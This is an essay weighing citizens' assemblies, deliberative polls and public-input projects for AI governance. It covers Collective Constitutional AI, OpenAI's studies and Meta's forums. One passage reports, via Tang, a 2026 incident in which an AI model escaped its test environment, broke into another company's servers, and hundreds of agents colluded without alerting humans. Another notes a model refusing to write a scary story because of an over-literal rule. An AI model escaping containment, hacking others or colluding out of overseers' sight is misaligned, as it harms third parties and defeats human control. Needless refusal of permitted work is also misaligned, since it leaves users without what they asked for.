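# Should citizens' assemblies and public deliberation decide how AI is developed?

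## What citizens could decide about AI, and the arguments for and against

Companies and governments make most of the important decisions about artificial intelligence. A handful of developers choose what to build, how their systems should behave and when to start selling them, and governments choose what to forbid. In recent years some political theorists, campaigners and officials have argued that ordinary people should make, or at least shape, some of these decisions, often through citizens' assemblies.

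A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Smaller ones are called citizens' panels or juries. Choosing people by lot is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust the draw to match the population in age, sex, education and region. Deliberation means discussion in which people hear information and opposing reasons before they settle on a view. The method has a track record outside AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites close to 600 cases that the OECD documented over twenty years. In Ireland, assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to referendums that changed the constitution. Much of the case for AI assemblies comes from Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital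 affairs.

Two related procedures, deliberative polls and Polis, also come up in debates about AI. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers the same survey before and after reading balanced briefings, talking in small groups and questioning experts. The poll measures how their opinions shift, rather than producing recommendations as an assembly does. Polis is an online tool where people vote on one another's short statements and software groups the voters by their pattern of votes. Very large numbers of people can take part, but they need not talk to each other.

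### Four decisions

Giving citizens a say over AI could mean letting them influence how a model behaves, which products a company releases, what the law requires, or how fast the technology advances. An assembly would have a different job in each case.

AI companies write the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a set of principles it calls a constitution. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version with input from the model and a few outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who talk to it. Since the company owns the document, it could adopt an assembly's advice quickly, but it could also ignore that advice.

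Decisions to release a model are harder to reverse. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model (the numbers that make up the trained system) only with researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked a week later (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Releasing a model also means judging whether the benefits to some people justify the risks to others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in autumn 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology. Austin replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

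On AI law, an assembly would advise politicians who have the power to act, roughly as the Irish assemblies did. But AI companies can operate from wherever the rules are weakest. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists this "jurisdictional arbitrage" among the reasons AI is unusually hard to steer.

Nobody currently decides the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. The pace results from how several companies and two governments act while watching one another. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement, and Altman agreed within hours. President Trump did not agree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". If a citizens' assembly recommended a slower pace, no single company or government could carry out the recommendation.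 Anyone who proposes such an assembly therefore has to explain how its recommendation would change what rivals do.

### What "democratising AI" means

AI companies often say they are democratising AI. Seger and colleagues, several of them then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, found that the phrase covers four separate goals. Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Democratising development means letting more people build and modify it, as Stability AI did when it let anyone download its image generator. Democratising profits means sharing them widely, through tax or a "Windfall Clause", under which a firm commits to giving away a meaningful share of its profits if they exceed about 1% of world output. Democratising governance means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how people use, build, share and regulate AI.

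These can conflict. If the public wants access to certain systems restricted, following its wishes makes governance more democratic but development less so. An AI tool for drug discovery, one of the paper's examples, would be directly useful mostly to pharmaceutical researchers, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. The public might well choose to license a few laboratories to run it and then distribute the resulting medicines widely. Access to computing power also helps small teams take part, but some of those teams may have harmful aims.

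A company can give a billion people a free chatbot without changing who governs AI. The case for citizens' assemblies concerns only governance. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider access is not good in itself, and that governance has the main role because it lets societies weigh broader use, development and profit-sharing against their risks.

### Why choose people by lot

Landemore and Tang start from the moral claim that the people AI will affect deserve a part in deciding about it. Landemore and colleagues noted that Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told Congress in 2023 that AI needed an agency like the one that regulates drugs, and that neither mentioned the public. Three years later, Landemore made the same complaint about "We Must Act Now", a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers that mentions society once, as a beneficiary.

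This claim is hard to refute because it does not depend on assemblies deciding well. But it doesn't justify assemblies in particular, since elections and referendums also give people a say. Defenders of choosing members by lot therefore need other arguments, and they offer two, that assemblies reason better and that they are harder to capture.

People with different lives notice different problems, so a nurse or a lorry driver may see something that a room of engineers misses. Landemore and colleagues say that assemblies therefore produce recommendations that better reflect the wider population's preferences and that people are more likely to accept. Tang went further in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, calling the resulting consensus "provably scale-free", meaning that 1,000 people and 100,000 people would tend to agree on the same thing. That claim is too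 strong, because even if two large random samples start with similar opinions, where they end up depends on the briefings, the facilitators and who happens to speak up. Tang added in the same conversation that most people would never receive an invitation and need other ways to take part.

Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the organisation DemocracyNext, explains on Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies* that members chosen by lot are harder to capture because they cannot seek re-election. They have no campaign to finance, so a lobbyist has less to offer them. This seems right, but members can still be influenced through the information and options they are given. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of briefing, they would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool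 that comes partly from the frontier companies. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials. Even if the members were hard to buy, those who supplied the materials and the constitutions could steer them fairly easily.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy dwells too much on sortition and deliberation, and should turn to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly disbands after it reports, whereas a trade union or church is still there to object if a company or ministry later drops the recommendations. Unions and religious groups have already organised around AI. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of the technology.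 A country can have both assemblies and lasting organisations, but an assembly without lasting allies has little recourse if those in power ignore it.

### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026, Landemore published a plan for worldwide public deliberation on AI. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She doubts there is time for that, so the plan begins with the fastest method available and then adds slower ones.

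The fast method is a consultation run by AI models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month, and their companies could ask all these users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would then turn the answers into an interim draft of a global constitution for AI within months. The results could be kept separate by region, to show both a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution and the development-first view that Landemore says is more common in Africa and India.

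In the next tier, people would deliberate online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They would test the draft and sometimes replace it. The slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. These would feed into a global assembly with the power to ratify, amend or supersede what came before. If time runs out early, the interim draft would remain.

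Landemore acknowledges several weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their views are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than respondents in any of those countries. A single model's summary would also be nearly impossible to audit, so she suggests having several models argue and record the positions they abandon.

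On representation, Landemore answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This comparison is somewhat generous to her plan, because those constitutions set up legislatures and courts that the excluded eventually used, and a global AI constitution would have neither. She likens its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments invoke and campaigners cite. She adds that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. Those penalties would exist only if powerful governments and companies had already agreed to impose them, and getting them to agree is most of the difficulty. The companies under discussion would also run the opening round, which is why she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

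### Could an assembly set the pace?

A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and national governments, could help slow the AI race. They say American companies are competing with each other within a larger race between the United States and China, and that the companies cite the larger race as a reason to resist binding rules.

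Landemore and Tang think such races are stag hunts, though many people assume they are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. In Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their places, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will.

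Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that each of two sides can pace its development or race, with these payoffs:

| One side's choice | Payoff if the rival paces | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3 for certain, so pacing is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. If two sides both want the slowdown but each gives the other a 60% chance of sticking to it, both will race. More rivals make a slowdown harder to achieve. If there are three, and each independently has a 90% chance of pacing, the chance that all three pace is about 73%, just below the 75% needed.

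An assembly might raise *p* by making racing politically damaging. If a government loses one point by defying a public verdict, racing is worth 2 and the threshold drops to 1/2. If each side can also see that the other faces this loss, each has more reason to expect restraint. But the loss has to be real on both sides. It is easy to imagine an American administration suffering politically for defying a well-known global assembly, though that is far from certain, and harder to imagine this happening to the Chinese government.

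Verification has a larger effect. Suppose inspectors catch a racing rival with probability *d*, early enough for the side that paced to resume racing and still get its payoff of 3. Pacing is then worth 4*p* + 3*d*(1 − *p*), and the threshold becomes 3(1 − *d*)/(4 − 3*d*). If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the threshold is 0.6. If they catch 90%, it is about 0.23, and pacing makes sense even for a side that mostly distrusts its rival.

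Landemore and Tang accept the need for inspection, but say that assurance also requires a witness whom all parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply thresholds the companies define, will not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. This is a good point, and it leaves a possible role for an assembly in choosing the thresholds and vouching for the process. But the proposal depends on Beijing and Washington trusting randomly chosen members of the public over, say, a joint team of their own inspectors, and it is unclear whether they would.

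The argument also depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing against a rival who paces is worth 5 instead of 3, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees a payoff more like 5. According to the essay, a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. How convincing that is depends on how likely one thinks ruin is. If the payoff is 5, reassurance alone is useless, but inspection still helps. If inspectors catch a cheat more than half the time, and the cheat then gets only 3, cheating on a rival who paces becomes worse than pacing. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang draws a comparison with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, where by Tang's account companies changed their refrigerants only once a treaty set an end date. That is an argument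 for binding rules, and it is in some tension with the view that assurance is enough.

Setting the pace of AI development need not mean slowing everything. In an interview summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says that uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power should move towards them and away from systems that nobody understands. An assembly could more usefully discuss which uses to accelerate and where to direct computing power than a single speed limit for all AI.

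### The case for leaving it to experts

Some AI governance work does not suit residents who meet over several weekends. Tang describes how, in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment to look for the answers and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents colluded, and none tried to alert a human. Somebody had to work out quickly what had happened. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue (2026) argues that an assembly is the wrong body for such a diagnosis because it takes too long, its members lack the specialised knowledge, and telling them the technical details could itself create a hazard.

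The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises a different objection in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022). He argues that broad participation takes time and money and largely duplicates government structures that democracies already have. He would rather make existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic.

Recent American politics casts some doubt on the idea that elected institutions are handling AI adequately. Hendrix collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the administration rejected a slowdown. This evidence is not decisive, because the polls worded their questions differently, respondents did not have to weigh the drawbacks of a slowdown, and elected governments may properly overrule majorities. But a voter who chooses a president on prices and immigration has not meaningfully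 authorised a policy on frontier AI, and an assembly could at least find out whether people hold the same opinion after considering those drawbacks.

The usual reply to the expert's case is to divide the work between citizens and experts. In Xiyue's version, citizens would say what society values and how much risk it will bear. They would also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose the incident and respond to it. For instance, an assembly might decide that a regulator can order a model offline for two weeks without a hearing but may not read users' conversations. The regulator could then respond to an attack without first convening 150 people.

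The line between ends and means is blurrier than this suggests. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on how much risk there is, and experts disagree about that. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tang, but many others would call that absurd. An assembly would get its estimate from whoever briefed it. Still, the division looks broadly right, because without it experts would make the value judgements too, and knowing how to train a neural network gives them no special authority to decide what risks other people should run. The division works best for laws and general rules about how models behave. Companies release products too often for an assembly to rule on each one, though it could set the criteria.

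### What safety advocates want from the public

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI are allies of the assembly movement. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public buy-in. The second condition gives the public something close to a veto, but the statement does not specify how to measure buy-in, and a poll, a referendum and an assembly could easily produce different results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is based on an older principle, that decisions which bind everyone require everyone's participation.

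Others appeal to governments. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". As Tang quotes it in SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The request leaves open who would use the tools. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also reports that people in the field say a pause is politically infeasible and favor settling for nudges. The essay counters that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill, even though it applied only to very large or costly models and required fairly little of them.

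The two camps could most easily disagree about delay. DemNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be an intentional way to slow things down just enough to reach legitimate decisions that take safety into account. Someone with Hubinger's odds in mind would welcome that if the companies waited for the result, but if they kept training while the assembly met, the months it took would be lost.

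Another worry is that companies will consult the public about how chatbots should talk to users but decide the larger questions themselves. There is some evidence for this so far. Meta held two public forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, and the topics Landemore mentions are chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivities and data retention.

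## Projects that put public views into a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, then trained one on the rules with the broadest support. The organisers knew of no earlier project like it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe every step in *Collective Constitutional AI* and have released the data, so outsiders can check much of the work.

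The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method. A model compares possible answers against a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and training pushes the chatbot towards the answers that fit the principle best. More commonly, developers pay workers to say which answer they prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than those workers' opaque choices. Anyone who wants a chatbot to follow the public's values can also swap in a different list of principles without changing the rest of the training.

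### How a thousand people wrote a constitution

A survey firm recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people already interested in the subject. The organisers assumed it would not bias the sample much, since a 2023 survey had found that 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT, but knowing of ChatGPT takes far less interest than reading about AI and discussing it.

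Participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable rule looked like, and seven of these came from Anthropic's own constitution.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that retraining could not achieve. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" for that last reason, which was reasonable for a chatbot that could only write text. But today's AI agents could report their users to the police, and people might well want a say in whether they should.

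To choose among the remaining statements, the organisers used group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted these voters into two groups. The score for a statement *s* is the share of agreement in one group multiplied by the share in the other:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Suppose 90% of voters are in group A and 10% are in group B, and 85% of group A but 35% of group B agree with a statement. Overall support is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%, which would win almost any ordinary vote. The statement still fails because its score is 0.85 × 0.35 = 0.30, far below the cut-off of 0.723.

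The cut-off of 0.723 was somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas, the last of which scored 0.723. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that training would work and the comparison would be fair. In practice, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups to be included (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). With three groups, 85% agreement in each would score only 0.61, so the same cut-off would have been much stricter.

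*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers this, as the example shows, but it protects only groups that vote differently from others on many statements. Deaf people who voted like everyone else on most questions would have no group of their own, and their objection to a single rule about captions would barely lower that rule's score.

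The method also favours uncontroversial rules, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which was included. Two opposing seed statements were left out because they lacked agreement across the groups. One put the common good above individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public's constitution therefore leaves the model to settle which comes first.

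Huang and colleagues take the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could get past partisan divides. The votes give this some support, since one side led by about 75 percentage points on the typical statement, even before the cut-off removed the contested ones. But most of the statements were easy to agree with. Two people can both want a chatbot to be fair and still disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is fair, and the vote could not measure that disagreement.

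### What the new rules did to the model

After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, the organisers had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's list. About half the concepts overlapped. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles were more often about what the model should do instead of what it should avoid. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

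| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo score from human raters) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score from human raters) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models scored essentially the same on ability and helpfulness. The gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and the paper labels that row "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. Whichever label is correct, the gap is small, since a 22-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons.

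The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that the given text does not answer, to measure whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The model with the public's constitution relied on stereotypes less on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The accessibility principle is a plausible cause, though nobody tested it separately.

The model trained on Americans' rules matched Americans' political opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, which is arguably what people had asked for. It also applied some rules too literally. One principle was to prefer the response that is "least scary", and the model refused when a tester asked for a very scary story about death. Another principle favored responses that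 showed signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model said "Absolutely!" and claimed that more data made it smarter, while Anthropic's version said that conversations did not change it. Participants never saw answers like these, so they had no chance to revise the rules behind them.

The experiment shows that the public's rules changed the model in roughly the expected direction. But no one measured how closely the model followed its constitution, so how faithfully it followed any one rule is unknown. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that this question remained open, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge it too.

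### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

OpenAI started in 2023 by giving $100,000 to each of ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) lists what the teams learned. Some found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team in the Philippines struggled because speech-recognition software worked badly in Tagalog and other local languages. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, which is a problem for any company that plans to ask the public once and train a model on the answer.

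The Collective Dialogues team, which looked for policies that opposing groups could all support, got the most encouraging result. Each guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But every session also included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote overrode them.

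OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems. In February 2025, the company announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications" to the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave.

Another exercise followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. Participants did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and researchers compared the two rankings. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and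 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than the Spec. It would help to know how the same model's rankings compare without the Spec, and how often two participants agreed with each other.

Where people and the Spec disagreed, a researcher and an automated system each drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording would allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or campaign, provided, as before, that it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual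 or group to manipulate them.

OpenAI turned down two more consequential requests, at least for now. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because it risked individualised targeting on a huge scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its intentions but needed more research and safeguards first.

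The refusal on political targeting looks right. Somebody who ranks four answers to one prompt has little reason to think about a campaign that sends a million different messages. But nobody raised this problem with the participants, and they might have reached the same conclusion if someone had. OpenAI concedes that participants judged each case without weighing such trade-offs, and that it never showed them the final proposals.

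Voting on Polis and ranking answers both collect public input without discussion, so participants in these projects, unlike those in an assembly or in Meta's forums, did not have to answer objections from people who disagreed. Huang and colleagues suggest adding deliberation to future versions, and OpenAI says it needs methods that give people more context and time. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

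### The moral graph

OpenAI gave one of its grants to the Meaning Alignment Institute for a project that went beyond counting votes. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that most rules people submit on Polis are too vague to guide a model. Lowe worked at OpenAI for most of the project.

They define a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for more than practical reasons. When someone chooses a restaurant for catching up with a close friend, whether it is open is a practical concern, while whether it allows an intimate conversation is a value.

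A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed people about their values. Each participant picked one of three possible user requests: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The chatbot asked what an AI should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about a time they had lived by that belief, or about a person they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to. It then summarized the answer in a "values card", which the participant could edit. One participant might want the AI to help the girl find people in her life with more experience, and another might want it to help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

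Participants next judged which values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had acted on one value and later came to act on another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one. Each link applies only in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress. The researchers call the resulting network of values a moral graph.

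Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links, to find the winning values. A link counts for more if it comes from a value with strong support. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A. In a simple count, A and D tie with one link each. With PageRank's usual settings, D scores 0.47, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.18, because D's link comes from A, which has a link of its own. The method assumes participants would also judge D wiser than B, although nobody compared the two directly, and the researchers say this assumption needs more testing.

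They tried the process on 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the group produced 85 distinct values and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair after seeing it beside two neighbouring values. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises for comparison, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy.

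These are good numbers, but people tend to feel heard when a polite chatbot spends a quarter of an hour drawing out their views and writing them up nicely, so the numbers are little evidence of whether the winning values are wise. The researchers offer one piece of evidence that they are. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, while it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is suggestive, but it concerns a single value, which came up in 22% of 60 conversations.

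The stories are a bigger problem. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A reader who agrees that the person in the story became wiser may be responding to how well the story is told, and might have agreed just as readily if the values had changed in the opposite direction. Showing some participants the reversed story would be an easy way to check. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. They also say that the process cannot settle conflicts in which one side must lose, and suggest separate models or a vote for those. They left training a model for later, so their study cannot show whether a chatbot that followed the graph would behave better.

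### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means consulting people to gain legitimacy while giving them no real influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned AI researchers about it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), three years before the first of these projects. They say people often take part in AI only by working for it, usually unpaid, such as when they identify photos to prove they are not robots. Companies may also consult people in short, one-off exercises, which are only for show if the experts ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation as justice" for an approach that requires long partnerships that benefit both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that communities in such a partnership would help decide whether to build a model at all.

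All the projects above were consultations. A consultation can have real influence, so that alone doesn't make them participation-washing. Whether a project was participation-washing depends on who set the question, who could reject the answer, and which results went into a model that people use.

| Case | Who set the question | Who could refuse the result | What reached a released model or its rules |
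|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | One added principle, on disability |
| OpenAI's August 2025 study | OpenAI | OpenAI | Changes to the Model Spec, including the one on political content |
| Moral graph | The researchers, with OpenAI's money | Any developer | Nothing from the 2024 study, which trained no model |
| Claude's January 2026 constitution | Anthropic, without asking the public | Anthropic | The whole document |

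Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the company added one of the public's 75 principles to its constitution when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Under this principle, the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic says adding it reduced stereotyping. Most of the constitution's other principles stayed as the company had published them in May 2023. About half the public's ideas were already in the constitution, so it reflected more of the public's views than one addition out of 75 suggests. But the organisers had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and that the rules would "directly instruct" its chatbot. That was true of an experimental model and of one principle in a commercial one, and most participants probably expected more.

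The companies have been fairly open about all this. Huang and colleagues write that they take seriously the risk of invoking the public's will to justify a model's principles, and that their method does not cover how a company governs itself. OpenAI calls its study an early experiment, released the data and lists legitimacy among its concerns. Each project had some influence and neither company claimed a mandate from the public, so "participation-washing" is too harsh a word for either. But the influence was slight, and the changes described here were easy for the companies to accept. If a company adopted a rule it disliked, that would be better evidence of shared power.

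Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026 without a public process, leaving the drafting to the small team that Landemore complained about. Fortune (2026) reports that the new document discusses whether an AI system could be conscious and have moral rights. The closest statement the public voted on in 2023 was "AI should have emotion", which failed because too few people agreed with it. Whether an AI should have emotions is a different question from whether Claude might be conscious, but the vote suggests that people would have had views on the second question too.

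A decent argument for leaving the drafting to a small team is that a coherent document is hard to assemble from votes on single sentences. The 2023 list, for example, includes an instruction to choose the response with "the least jealousy towards humans". But the public could still take part by commenting on a draft, or by choosing between several complete ones, as the council that Tech Policy Press proposed would do.

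Anthropic says the constitution reflects its current thinking and will evolve, which leaves open who will decide how it changes. Public control of the document would also have a limited effect, because it applies only to Anthropic's mainline production models, which may not include those the company uses internally or for research.

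## Controlled studies of what deliberation changes

The people who voted on Anthropic's rules or ranked answers for OpenAI did so alone. Some of them might have asked for something different after hearing from experts and arguing with strangers. Deliberative polls can test this, especially when researchers give the same surveys to a control group of similar people who do not deliberate. Meta has run several of these polls, which it calls Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

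### Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe the October 2023 forum in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and assigned another 1,502 to the control group. In the end, 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

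Each country held its own forum over a weekend. Participants received briefings with arguments for and against 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. They discussed the proposals by video call, in groups that Meta says had eight to ten people. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and intervened when someone was uncivil. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

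Participants' answers might have changed anyway, because of the news or simply because they were answering the same survey twice. Chang and colleagues therefore subtract the change among the controls:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, Brazilian participants' support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support among Brazilian controls rose by 0.09, so the estimated effect is −1.15.

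| Proposal | Country | Participants, before and after | Controls, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| The same | United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | +0.99 |
| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | Germany | 5.32 → 5.80 | 6.02 → 5.49 | +1.01 |
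| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | United States | 7.50 → 7.55 | 7.49 → 7.30 | +0.25 (not significant) |
| Use online activity to personalise answers | United States | 5.18 → 5.07 | 5.54 → 5.48 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The report makes 144 of these comparisons, covering 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore did change some opinions, but usually by too little for the study to detect. With a few hundred people in each group, the study could easily miss an effect of less than half a point.

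The clearest pattern was that participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became more opposed to the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge, but more supportive of it when users knew and could delete their history. American opposition to use without the user's knowledge rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. Americans also became less demanding about disclosure. The share who wanted a chatbot to say it was a bot in every reply fell from 33.6% to 19%, and more of them came to think that telling people once, at registration, was enough.

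Chang and colleagues say that the opinions that did not change also matter, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable, but on those proposals Meta could have learned much the same thing from an ordinary poll with far less effort.

### What the control group can and cannot show

About 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls finished. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in them than people who fill in a second questionnaire, and may be more willing to change their minds. YouGov weighted both groups by age, gender and education, but that does not remove differences in interest or open-mindedness.

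The usual remedy is to compare everyone invited, including those who stayed away, with everyone assigned to the control group. That is impossible here because, of the invitees, the organisers sent the second survey only to those who attended. The estimates are therefore better evidence about people who accept an invitation than about the whole public, although Chang and colleagues say the results generalise to each country's population. This matters less for a citizens' assembly, since its members also choose whether to accept.

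The German results need the most caution. Before anyone had deliberated, German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals. More than half of the largest German effect, on national sources, came from the controls, whose support fell by 0.53 points while participants' support rose by 0.48. The calculation assumes that participants' support would have fallen as much without the forum. That may be true, but the controls may instead have been an unusual group.

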